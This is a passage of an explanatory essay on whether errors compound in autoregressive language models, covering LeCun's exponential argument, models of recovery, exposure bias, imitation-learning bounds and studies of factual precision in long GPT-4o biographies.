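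These examples show that unusual input can break a model, but not that a model will produce such input for itself as it writes. Razied, a commenter quoted in the LessWrong essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, describes how that could happen. In Razied's example, a model analyzing a chess game writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books don't contain mistakes of this kind, so the model now has to continue a text unlike those it learned from. It treats its mistake as true, and its moves eventually stop making sense. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. It is a better reason for pessimism than the formula because it explains why one error might lead to another.

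### Errors that cannot be undone

By LeCun's definition, a text leaves the tree of correct answers when no continuation can make it correct, so an error in this sense is permanent. If a reader accepts an answer that gives a wrong date and then corrects it, the wrong date alone does not take the text out of the tree. The text leaves the tree only if the model stops without correcting the date. How often this happens depends on how well the model checks its work, and it may be much rarer than factual mistakes.

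The writer Gwern made this objection more bluntly in the same LessWrong discussion. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can reach a wrong result and then correct it. The final answer can therefore become more likely to be right as the text grows, even though the chance that every token so far is right can only fall.

Razied replied that this refutes only the claim about factual errors, and offered a separate argument from information theory. If a model's writing differs even slightly from the human writing it learned from, then as its texts get longer, they become exponentially less probable as human writing than typical human texts of the same length. If the difference is 0.01 per token (in natural-log units), a typical 1,000-token text by the model is about 22,000 times less probable.

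The essay's author answered that this happens with almost any two processes that produce long sequences, and that it doesn't make either of them wrong. Two historians with slightly different styles would each be extremely unlikely to write the other's book word for word, yet both books could be accurate. Razied then wrote that they had become less convinced that language models were doomed.

LeCun himself responds by narrowing the claim. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that systems in which a language model generates many candidate answers and a separate network picks the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He had earlier called this approach "incredibly wasteful" on the Lex Fridman Podcast, since the model has to run once for every candidate.

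This is partly fair, because (1 − e)ⁿ describes a single answer that nobody checks. But it doesn't address Gwern's example, in which a model corrects its own mistake halfway through a text by generating more tokens as usual, without a second network.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes to settle the matter with an experiment that pairs a language model with a verifier such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. When Lean rejects a step, the model can go back and try another. The experiment would measure how success changes with length and see which of three accounts fits best: LeCun's formula, a constant success rate at every length, or a chain that moves between correct and incorrect states and can recover. If the chain fit best, Miranda argues, researchers should compare language models with and without verifiers,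 rather than compare language models to energy-based models.

His post describes the test but has no results. LeCun's formula is the special case of the chain in which recovery never happens, so the chain will always fit the data at least as well. A fairer test would fit both to short outputs and see which better predicts success on long ones.

### A chain that can recover

The chain itself is simple enough to work out by hand. Let q be the probability that a correct state becomes wrong at the next step, and r the probability that a wrong state becomes correct again. If cₜ is the chance of being in the correct state after t steps, then

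cₜ₊₁ = (1 − q) × cₜ + r × (1 − cₜ)

The chance stops changing when as many runs leave the correct state as return to it, which means that q × c = r × (1 − c). Solving for c gives

c = r / (q + r)

With an error probability of q = 0.03 and no recovery (r = 0), the limit is 0, and the chance of being correct after 100 steps is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, as in LeCun's formula. With r = 0.25, the limit is 0.25 / 0.28, or 89.3%. The chance of being correct comes within half a percentage point of that limit in ten steps and stays there however long the run lasts.

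Only 4.8% of runs get through 100 steps without a mistake, with or without recovery. But a run with recovery usually spends only about four steps in the wrong state after each mistake. Even weak recovery helps a lot. If r is 3%, the same as q, the chain settles into being in the correct state 50% of the time.

This model suits tasks in which only the current state matters. An agent looking for a bug can suspect the wrong file for a while without harm, as long as it has the right one by the end. A biography is different because every claim stays on the page, and each wrong one needs its own correction. Correction slows the decay in a text like this but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example with repairs, 37% of 100-claim articles ended up free of uncorrected errors, but only 0.004% of 1,000-claim articles would.

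### Failures that are permanent

Some mistakes are irreversible, particularly when an agent acts on the outside world. Returning to an earlier saved state does not take back an email or a payment, and Wang and colleagues point out that the agent may then make the same payment again. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a key to each request, so that the receiving system can recognize a duplicate. A language model writes the request afresh on each attempt, so the new version may not match the old key.

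Wang and colleagues' example from the first section has the same error and recovery rates as the chain above, but adds a state that a run can never leave. At each step, a contaminated run has a 5% chance of entering this state.

| Chance of being in the correct state | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 4.8% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| 25% recovery, no permanent failure | 89% | 89% | 89% |
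| 25% recovery, 5% permanent failure | 58% | 9% | 0.9% |

The decay returns because some runs now fail permanently. After the first few steps, about 9% of the surviving runs are contaminated at any moment, and 5% of those fail at the next step, so about 0.46% of the surviving runs are lost at each step. The number of surviving runs halves about every 150 steps. Without recovery, the chance of being in the correct state halves every 23 steps.

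LeCun's exponential applies to permanent failures in long runs, not to errors in general. With these invented numbers, errors are more than six times as common per step as permanent failures. If each step has some chance of permanent failure, and that chance doesn't shrink over time, a long enough run will almost certainly end in one, though it matters in practice whether that takes a hundred steps or a million.

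### The same algebra, read optimistically

Sinha and colleagues use LeCun's premises to reach a much more hopeful conclusion. If p is the probability of getting a step right, the chance of completing H steps is pᴴ. Setting this equal to the success rate we want, s, and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
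| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate ten times as long. The improvement would barely show up on a test of 100 separate steps, where the expected number of errors falls from 1 to 0.1. To go from 32 steps to 64 at a 50% success rate, accuracy has to rise by about 1.1 percentage points, from 97.9% to 98.9%. The next doubling takes only another half a point. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the length of task a model can handle keeps doubling.

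Small differences in accuracy can also produce large differences in how many steps models can complete. When Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps of their running-total task a model could carry out in a single turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. Under the formula, GPT-5's error rate per step was therefore about a fifth of Claude's, whatever success rate we require.

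Razied had drawn the opposite lesson from the same relationship, arguing that halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat" but "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. Both readings of the algebra are right. They differ over how hard it is to halve the error rate, which the formula does not determine.

In a post he marks as a draft, Miranda hypothesizes that the leading AI companies have used more data, computing power and training to push the error rate e so low that the usable length, roughly 1/e tokens, exceeds what most users need. The formula gives a success rate of about 37% at that length. He notes that in 2022 a person had to supervise practically every step a model took, while in 2026 agents routinely carry out many steps alone, even though the basic architecture is the same.

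However, better recovery could produce the same progress. In the chain with permanent failure, halving the chance of an error from 3% to 1.5% raises the half-length from 150 steps to about 290. Keeping the error rate at 3% and raising the chance of recovery from 25% to 55% has almost exactly the same effect. To tell the two apart, researchers have to count errors and repairs separately within the runs.

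## Exposure bias

The formula (1 − e)ⁿ takes the error rate as given. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on other people's text and having it continue its own, and it could make that rate rise as a text gets longer. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much harm this does. Much of the theory comes from robotics, where the same problem arises when a machine learns to drive by watching a person. In this section, a step is one token of text or one action by such a machine.

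### Training on correct text

During standard training, a model that reads "Bach died in" has to predict "Leipzig". Suppose it gives "Vienna" a higher probability. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make "Leipzig" more likely, then moves on to the next token with the original text, "Bach died in Leipzig". The wrong guess never enters the context. This method, called teacher forcing, minimizes the sum over all positions of

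−log p(next token in the training text | preceding tokens in the training text)

When the model is generating text, nobody replaces "Vienna" with "Leipzig". It has to continue from "Bach died in Vienna", and it may have had little practice with text like that. But the "correct" text in teacher forcing is only text from the training data, which contains many false statements and some examples of people correcting themselves, so a model trained this way could still learn some ability to recover.

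Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that errors "can accumulate quickly along the generated sequence." They proposed randomly choosing, at each position during training, whether to put the original token or the model's own guess into the context, and using more guesses as training goes on. The method helped them win a 2015 image captioning contest.

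*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that scheduled sampling is slow because the model has to produce its guesses one after another. Scheduled sampling also keeps the original token as the target, whatever the model has just written. If the original sentence is "The concert began at eight" and the model writes "at" in place of "began", training teaches it to write "at" again.

Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues avoided this problem in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) with an early use of reinforcement learning on a model's own text. In their words, "the model is trained as it is tested". It wrote a whole summary, translation or caption by itself, and the training program scored the result and made high-scoring outputs more likely.

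### The quadratic bound

In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the learner to predict what the expert did in each situation the expert encountered. A careful driver's recordings contain few views from the edge of the road, so a car trained on them has few examples to follow if it drifts there. Teacher forcing is behavior cloning applied to text.

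*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a limit that Ross and Bagnell derived in 2010 on how bad this can get. It applies to a task of T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of ε in the situations the expert encounters, the learner's expected total loss is at most T²ε higher than the expert's.

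The reasoning is easiest to follow when the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. Until its first mistake, the learner is in exactly the situations the expert would have been in. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the learner's error rate at that step. After the mistake, the learner may be somewhere unfamiliar and could pay the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which can't add up to more than T. Summing over the steps gives

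extra cost ≤ ε₁ × T + ε₂ × T + … + ε_T × T = T²ε

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected cost would be Tε, or 0.1. The table shows two intermediate cases with the same error rate at every step.

| Effect of a mistake | Expected cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Only its own step is wrong | 0.1 |
| Every output is wrong until another mistake reverses it | 4.7 |
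| Every later output is wrong | 4.9 |
| Upper bound, T²ε | 10 |

The 4.7 comes from a formula by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite as proof that total error can grow with the square of the length. The formula describes a learner that only has to repeat the previous symbol, a 0 or a 1, and occasionally flips it. After a flip, it goes on copying the wrong symbol. It makes only 0.1 copying errors per run on average, and the other wrong outputs are copies of earlier ones. If we judged each step against the learner's own previous output, as Sinha and colleagues do in their running-total task, the error rate would be flat.

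The upper bound describes the worst case, and the actual number of wrong steps can be much lower. The same ε is compatible with 0.1 or 10 expected wrong steps, depending on how mistakes affect later steps, which ε does not measure. To reach 10, the learner would need a 10% chance of error on the first step, no chance of a first error later, and a task in which that one error makes every later step wrong. With 1,000 steps at the same ε, the bound is 1,000 wrong steps, so it rules nothing out.

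### Asking the expert for help

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it encountered with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on the original runs and all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the data include examples of how to steer away from the edge of the road.

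The improved bound depends on how much one mistake costs if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Call the largest such cost u. Start with a run that the expert controls throughout, and hand over one more step at a time to the learner. Each handover adds at most u times the chance that the learner departs from the expert's choice at that step, so the total is

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

If the expert can get back on track at once, u is about 1 and the bound in our example is 0.1. If recovery takes five steps, the bound is about 0.5. If the mistake can't be undone, as with a sent email, u can be as large as 100, which brings DAgger's bound back to 10, the same as behavior cloning's.

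The bounds of 0.1 and 10 are not directly comparable, because ε in the 0.1 bound is the error rate in the learner's own situations, which may be harder than the expert's. If the learner gets 0.5% of its own situations wrong rather than 0.1%, the bound with u = 1 rises to 0.5.

DAgger also needs an expert to consult during training. Ordinary language-model training has only fixed text, which doesn't show how its writer would have continued after a model's mistake, so the method doesn't carry over directly. It can work when a larger model serves as the expert for a smaller one.

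### How much error accumulates in generated text

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, used these bounds to measure accumulation in a real language model. They wanted to know how far the model's next-token probabilities were from those of an ideal model, or oracle. For each context, they averaged

log (oracle's probability of the next token / model's probability of it)

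over the tokens the oracle might choose. This is zero if the two agree. Let ε be its average over texts from the oracle, and let R(l) be its total over the first l tokens of texts the model wrote itself. Their accumulated error is R(l) / ε. Without accumulation, it equals l, and under the worst-case bound it could reach l². They also report the excess, the percentage by which R(l) exceeds l × ε.

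The model was the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), with 117 million parameters. A true oracle doesn't exist, so Arora and colleagues used GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia articles in its place. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. They tried several decoding methods, which are rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities.

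| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (always the likeliest token) | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search (keeps the five likeliest continuations) | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling with probabilities flattened (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that total 94% probability | 49% | 22% |

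Human text had a repetition score of about 3%. Since ε is the same for every decoding method, the differences in excess error come from the contexts the model generated. Greedy decoding in particular kept repeating one sentence about a blockade.

Accumulated error grows faster than length but stays far below the quadratic bound, although Arora and colleagues describe its growth as nearly quadratic. An excess of 61% over 500 tokens means an accumulated error of about 805, where no accumulation would give 500 and the worst case 250,000. If the excess grows in proportion to length, doubling a text from 250 to 500 tokens multiplies the accumulated error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth.

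Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, doesn't capture any of this because it summarizes how well the model predicts each token of real text given the real text before it. The model's own mistakes are never part of that context. When Arora and colleagues compared texts cut off at different lengths, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with ε, but only 0.40 with R(l) / l, the average error on the model's own text. The first correlation is expected because log perplexity estimates ε plus a constant. The second shows that perplexity is a weak predictor of how well a model continues its own output.

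None of these figures measure whether the text is true. At temperature 1.2, the setting with the lowest excess error, GPT-2 continued a passage about the American Civil War with General Grant's arrest at a "Battle of Camp Amish". The sentence is fluent and not repetitive, but the battle is invented. The oracle is also unreliable in unusual contexts. It was trained on Wikipedia, which doesn't contain the same sentence twenty times in a row, so its predictions may be poor where the measured error is highest.

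### Swapping the preceding text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*), had already tested the idea more directly by changing the prefix a model continues from. If conditioning on its own text makes a model's output worse, the output should be noticeably better after real text. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by either the article's real continuation or one the model had generated. The model then generated another 20 tokens.

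Replacing the model's text with real text improved standard quality scores by about 1% at most, and the gain hardly changed as the inserted passage grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Passages of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results. Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of the new tokens at 3.61 on average after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's own. The gap in how well the new text fitted what came before was about 3%, and it didn't grow with length either.

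He and colleagues then replaced 30% of the real text's tokens with random ones. This lowered the quality score by about 10%, showing that the test could detect damage. Shuffling the words had a similar effect. But when the model continued writing after a shuffled passage, the damage faded as it produced more text. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps small distortions from building up.

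The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. He and colleagues mostly sampled short stretches from the model's full probability distribution, while Arora and colleagues found the largest excess over long stretches with greedy decoding and beam search. With plain sampling, Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39% at the full length. If that excess built up evenly, it would average under 5% over the first 60 tokens. That is still more than He and colleagues found, but the models and measures also differed.

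Self-recovery may also reflect a model's limited use of its context. He et al. point out that a model that ignored its context completely would pass their test, since nothing in the context could affect its output. Similarly, a model that makes little use of distant text will recover from a shuffled passage once that passage is far enough back. Better models use more of their context, which gives them more chances both to detect a mistake and to build on it.

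As with Arora's figures, a model can recover well-formed language without recovering the facts. One of He and colleagues' test articles was about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer. Continuing from 100 tokens of its own text, the model wrote that he flew Mitsubishi Zeros, which were Japanese fighters, in the weeks after the war. Continuing from 100 tokens of the real article, it wrote that he commanded a squadron just back from France in 1942. Both continuations are fluent but unreliable, so a fluency score would hardly distinguish them.

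### When imitation does not depend on length

The quadratic bound starts from the average error per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gets a better result by starting from whole runs. Suppose again that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. Until the learner first departs from the expert, both are in the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree during a run is the same whichever of them is in control. That chance can therefore be measured on the expert's runs and applied unchanged to the learner's.

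In our example, the learner is wrong on 0.1% of steps in the expert's runs. If these errors are concentrated in as few runs as possible, it disagrees with the expert in 0.1% of runs. If they are spread out with one per run, it disagrees in 10%. Each run with a disagreement has a cost of at most 100, so the expected cost is at most 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second. We can distinguish these cases by the chance that a run contains any disagreement, but not by the average error per step, which is the same in both.

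Ordinary language-model training happens to work at the level of whole runs. The logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the entire text, so minimizing the sum makes entire training texts as likely as possible. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner trained this way has

extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2N / δ) / n

where R is the highest possible cost of a whole run, N is the number of models the learner can choose from, and n is the number of example runs. The length T doesn't appear.

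This result has four assumptions:

- One of the available models matches the expert exactly.
- The range of models doesn't have to grow with length, as when a single set of parameters handles every position.
- The cost of a run has a fixed ceiling, such as one pass-or-fail mark for a whole text.
- The expert is deterministic.

The last assumption rules out human writers. Without it, the bound still doesn't depend on length, but it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. If every step carries its own penalty, R grows with T and so does the bound. If the expert also varies its choices, the number of examples needed grows with T² in the worst case.

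The theorem assumes that the learner trains on complete runs of the same length as those in the test, and longer runs contain more steps to learn from. It doesn't cover a model that trains on page-length texts and then has to write a book. The bound is also too loose to be useful for large models. With a billion parameters of 16 bits each and R = 1, it drops below 1 only after about 90 billion training texts.

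Foster and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. The learner's shortfall didn't grow as runs went from 50 to 500 steps with a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, and in the game it shrank a little. It grew slightly with length in a simple driving task, and clearly in the only language-like task, where a small transformer had to close brackets in the right order. They argue that longer bracket sequences need a more complex model, which breaks the second assumption. As evidence, they show that a measure of the expert network's complexity also rose with length.

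*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block et al., 2025) drops the first assumption. Real models probably can't match their training text exactly. A small model can't fully imitate a larger one, and no model can store every date on the internet. Suppose the best available model is at a distance d from the truth, where distance measures how much two distributions over whole texts differ. The paper shows that next-token training can return a model whose distance is roughly d × T, up to the maximum possible, where T is the number of tokens in the text. With d = 0.001 and T = 100, the trained model's distance could be about 0.1, and more data wouldn't fix it.

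The data contain enough information to avoid this. A method that compares models by the probabilities they give to entire texts can stay within a constant multiple of d, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. Any training method that adds up separate losses for each token has a worst case in which the distance grows at least in proportion to T. The example that proves this uses an extremely small d, which halves with every extra token, so at 100 tokens even 100 × d is negligible. It also assumes separate parameters for every position, unlike a transformer. The proof shows that the ratio can't be improved in general, but not how much this harms an actual language model.

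These results suggest that in factual writing, exposure bias should matter less when the model can reproduce its sources well than when it has to approximate them. The risk would then be greatest for obscure subjects, where models already make more mistakes.

### Training on the model's own output

Reinforcement learning, which Ranzato and colleagues applied to short texts, is now a standard part of training for reasoning models and agents. The exposure bias argument assumes that a model is trained only on correct text, which is no longer true of these models. Their training contexts include their own mistakes, and an answer that recovers from a mistake can still earn a high score. This may help explain why the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task coped with planted errors, though those models also wrote out their reasoning before each answer.

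However, a single score for a long run gives little indication of which step went wrong. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) tries to combine the benefits of both approaches. A small model and a stronger teacher take turns controlling a programming agent, and the teacher labels each turn with what it would have done. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3% of the test tasks, more than representative published agents twice its size. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has the expert take over at a random point in the student's run and finish the task. This takes less work than labeling every turn, but it loses DAgger's guarantee because the expert, rather than the student, reaches the situations after the switch.

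*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures exposure bias directly in distillation, where a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. For models that handle both images and text, it adds up the gap between student and teacher across tokens, once after reference text and once after the student's own text. The difference between the two totals widens with length, though even a constant extra error per token would make it widen.

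In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on solutions written by larger teacher models. They compared the student's next-token predictions after its own partial solutions with its predictions after the teacher's, and found that the two generally moved further apart as solutions got longer. They attribute this to accumulating errors, but two correct solutions can take different routes, and a model should then predict different next tokens. The teacher's predictions also moved apart in the same comparison, as we would expect if the texts themselves were diverging.

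Wang and colleagues interpret the teacher's result as a "reversed exposure bias", in which the teacher gives poor guidance after the student's mistakes because it is unfamiliar with them. This would be a problem for DAgger, whose better bound relies on an expert that can recover from such mistakes. They let the student make small mistakes, but when it strays too far, they return to the last safe point and have the teacher continue from there. This improved results on reasoning tasks by about 3% on average. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher on the student's unfinished answers beforehand. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes the compromise of making training contexts resemble the student's own work, but not so closely that the teacher becomes unreliable.

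The clearest before-and-after measurement comes from outside language. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) tests a model that generates sequences of stock market messages. Over 500 messages, the gap between generated and real sequences grew 3.1-fold from the first 25 messages to the last 25, while the gap between real sequences stayed flat. Adversarial training, which rewards output that is hard to tell from real data, reduced the build-up by 26%, while more of the ordinary training had no effect. This is good evidence that the training method matters, but it doesn't show that each step became more error-prone, because a simulated price that rises slightly too fast at every step would also drift further from the real one.

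Training a model on its own output doesn't guarantee that it will learn to fix its mistakes. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Kumar and colleagues that models fine-tuned on examples of self-correction could fix the original model's errors but not their own, which is a case of exposure bias. Reinforcement learning is the obvious remedy because it trains a model on its own output, but when the 2026 study applied it to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, they still didn't learn to correct themselves in that language.

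What the model learns also depends on what the grader checks. If the grader checks only the final answer to a math problem, a false statement in the reasoning doesn't lower the score as long as the answer is right. In a biography, however, readers may believe any false statement the model makes.

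## Why longer texts are less accurate

When a model writes more about a subject, a larger share of its claims tends to be false. The three main explanations are that early mistakes lead to later ones, that a longer context makes errors more likely even if everything in it is true, and that the model runs out of facts it knows well (facts exhaustion). In this section, a step is one claim.

The explanations make different predictions about what happens if we change the text.

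| Change | Propagation | Long context | Facts exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early claim becomes false | Later claims get worse | No effect | No effect |
| A long passage on another topic comes first | Later claims get worse if errors carry over | Later claims get worse | No effect |
| The same number of words covers two topics instead of one | Precision rises only if errors stay within their topic | No effect | Precision rises |
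| The user specifies every fact to include | Precision still falls | Precision still falls | Precision need not fall |

### Telling the best-known facts first

Suppose a model tells 50 facts about a person in order of confidence, and no claim affects any other. Each of the first ten claims has a 96% chance of being right, each of the next ten 93%, and so on down to 84%. If pᵢ is the chance that claim i is right, the expected precision of a text of n claims is the average

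P(n) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The last column of the table shows a different model, in which all the facts are equally well known. Each claim starts with a 4% chance of being wrong, and every earlier error adds 3.3 percentage points to that chance.

| Claims in the text | Newest ten claims, best-known first | Whole text, best-known first | Whole text, propagation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
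| 20 | 93% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 30 | 90% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| 40 | 87% | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| 50 | 84% | 90.0% | 90.1% |

Average precision falls by six points even when errors don't propagate. It falls only half as fast as the accuracy of the newest claims, because the average still includes the early ones. The two models are almost impossible to tell apart by comparing short texts with long ones, but easy to tell apart with a prefix intervention. Making the first claim false changes nothing else in the first model, but in the second it adds about four further errors and lowers the precision of the remaining claims by about eight points.

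### Short and long answers from GPT-4o

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested all three explanations on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers asked it for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and varied only the requested length. Precision in the biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

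If a longer biography repeats the claims of the shorter one and adds new ones at the same rate per word, these averages imply that the second hundred words were roughly 90% accurate and the next three hundred roughly 89%. By this estimate, the error rate nearly doubled after the first hundred words and then barely changed. Precision by sentence in the same study followed a similar pattern, with 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first.

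Accuracy seems to start very high, then drop and stay level for a long stretch, rather than decline steadily. Biographies tend to open with nationality, profession and date of birth, which a model is likely to get right. If errors had compounded, the error rate would still have been climbing at 500 words.

### Testing for propagation

The researchers first checked whether errors in the biographies tend to follow one another. They coded each claim as xₜ = 1 if unsupported and 0 if supported, and calculated the autocorrelation between claims k positions apart:

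rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the share of unsupported claims in that biography. The cascades reported by ul Islam and colleagues are hard to interpret because familiar and obscure subjects are mixed together. Comparing each claim with its own biography's average avoids this problem. The autocorrelation was about 0.1 for neighboring claims and close to zero for claims two to eight positions apart.

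With an error rate of 9%, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is wrong about 18% of the time after a wrong claim and 8% of the time after a right one. Some of this gap probably comes from splitting one mistake into several claims. Even if one error causing the next explained all of it, the effect disappears by the second claim, so it could not build up over hundreds of words.

In the second test, a prefix intervention, the researchers made the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o continue from there. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

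| | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the first sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Precision of the second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Precision of everything after the first | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The half-point drop in the second sentence could easily be due to chance, since 183 sentences contain only about 800 claims. If a 500-word biography has about 60 claims, each error would have to add about two points to the error rate of every later claim for propagation to explain the whole decline from 94.5% to 90.5%. The falsified openings should then have lowered precision in the rest of the text by about two points, but it rose by 0.4 points.

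So errors of this kind don't explain the decline. However, little else in an actor's biography depends on his exact birthday. A wrong profession, or confusion with someone of the same name, would affect many more later claims. Early errors do matter in some other tasks.

### Testing for long context and exhaustion

To test the effect of context, the researchers had GPT-4o write a biography in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life in about 100 to 500 words. The second always covered the person's career in 200 words, and the researchers measured precision only on this section. Its precision went from 92.50% to 92.26% as the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, and from 92.49% to 92.79% as the personal-life section grew from about 150 to 450.

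This is also a good test of propagation, because a longer first section contains more mistakes. In 400-word sections on early and personal life, more than one claim in six was unsupported, so 300 extra words would have added around six errors. The career section was no less accurate despite these errors, though mistakes about somebody's childhood may have little bearing on their career. The test also covers contexts of only 500 words, a tiny fraction of what an agent's context can hold after hundreds of tool calls.

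To test for facts exhaustion, the researchers compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split evenly between two. They combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same pair of topics equally. Splitting the words raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points, depending on the pair. For early life and career, precision rose from 86.02% to 88.27%. By the same rough calculation as before, the first 200 words on a topic were about 88% accurate and the next 200 about 84%.

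Since the answers were equally long in both conditions, total length cannot explain the gain. Errors spreading within a topic could explain it, because a 400-word account of somebody's childhood has twice as many earlier claims that could be wrong as a 200-word account. The birthday experiment is evidence against this, but only for errors that little of the later text depends on. The checker may also contribute to the gain if it finds less evidence for obscure details.

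One of the paper's examples doesn't fit facts exhaustion very well. In a 200-word text on the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which the researchers marked as an error. In its 100-word version, it dated his term from February 2010. The model gave a different date for the same event when it wrote less, so it hadn't simply run out of facts.

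The case for facts exhaustion is good, but it rests partly on ruling out other explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't observe what GPT-4o knew and that their results may not apply to other models.

### Whether models know the later facts less well

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT's knowledge more directly in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*. They turned claims from biographies it had written into questions with proposed answers, such as "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" and "American", and asked it whether each answer was true or false. They then asked again with a third option, "None of the above".

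With this option available, ChatGPT no longer accepted many answers it had accepted before. Among supported claims, this happened more often the later the claim had appeared in the biography. ChatGPT judged each claim without seeing the biography, so neither earlier mistakes nor a long context could have affected its judgment. Its knowledge of the later facts seems to have been weaker, even when it got them right, as facts exhaustion predicts.

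The pattern was weaker in six newer models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Their ability to recognize their own correct claims varied less with position, but they still made more unsupported claims later in the text. Tu and colleagues suggest that error propagation explains part of this increase, but they did not test this by altering the earlier text.

Facts exhaustion can't be the only cause of declining accuracy, because accuracy also falls when the model can't choose which facts to give, as in ul Islam and colleagues' five-question requests. They attribute that drop to the growing load of handling several requests at once. Exhaustion could explain it only if the later questions were harder. In the DNA translation task, which doesn't involve knowledge that could run out, Amit and colleagues found that the accuracy of the whole preceding output mattered about twice as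 much as that of its last ten letters.

### Where the errors fall

Other researchers have looked at the order of right and wrong claims within each text. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, use the term semantic drift for a gradual loss of relevance, coherence or truth as a text goes on. To measure it, they look for the point that best divides a text into a mostly true beginning and a mostly false end. The score for a division after claim k is

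½ × (share of the first k claims that are supported + share of the rest that are unsupported)

and a text's drift score is the highest value for any k. A score of 1 means that every supported claim comes before every unsupported one.

Biographies of 500 people by Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, had an average score of 0.78. Spataru and colleagues expect about 0.5 from a text with no clear order, but choosing the best division raises the score even for a shuffled text, so 0.78 is less impressive than it sounds. For example, a biography might have 47 claims in random order, 21 of them supported. If the first claim happens to be supported, dividing the text right after it already gives a score of ½ × (1 + 26/46), or 0.78.

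The comparison with shuffled texts is better evidence. In that comparison, the order was statistically significant in more than 40% of the biographies, so the tendency is real but far from universal.

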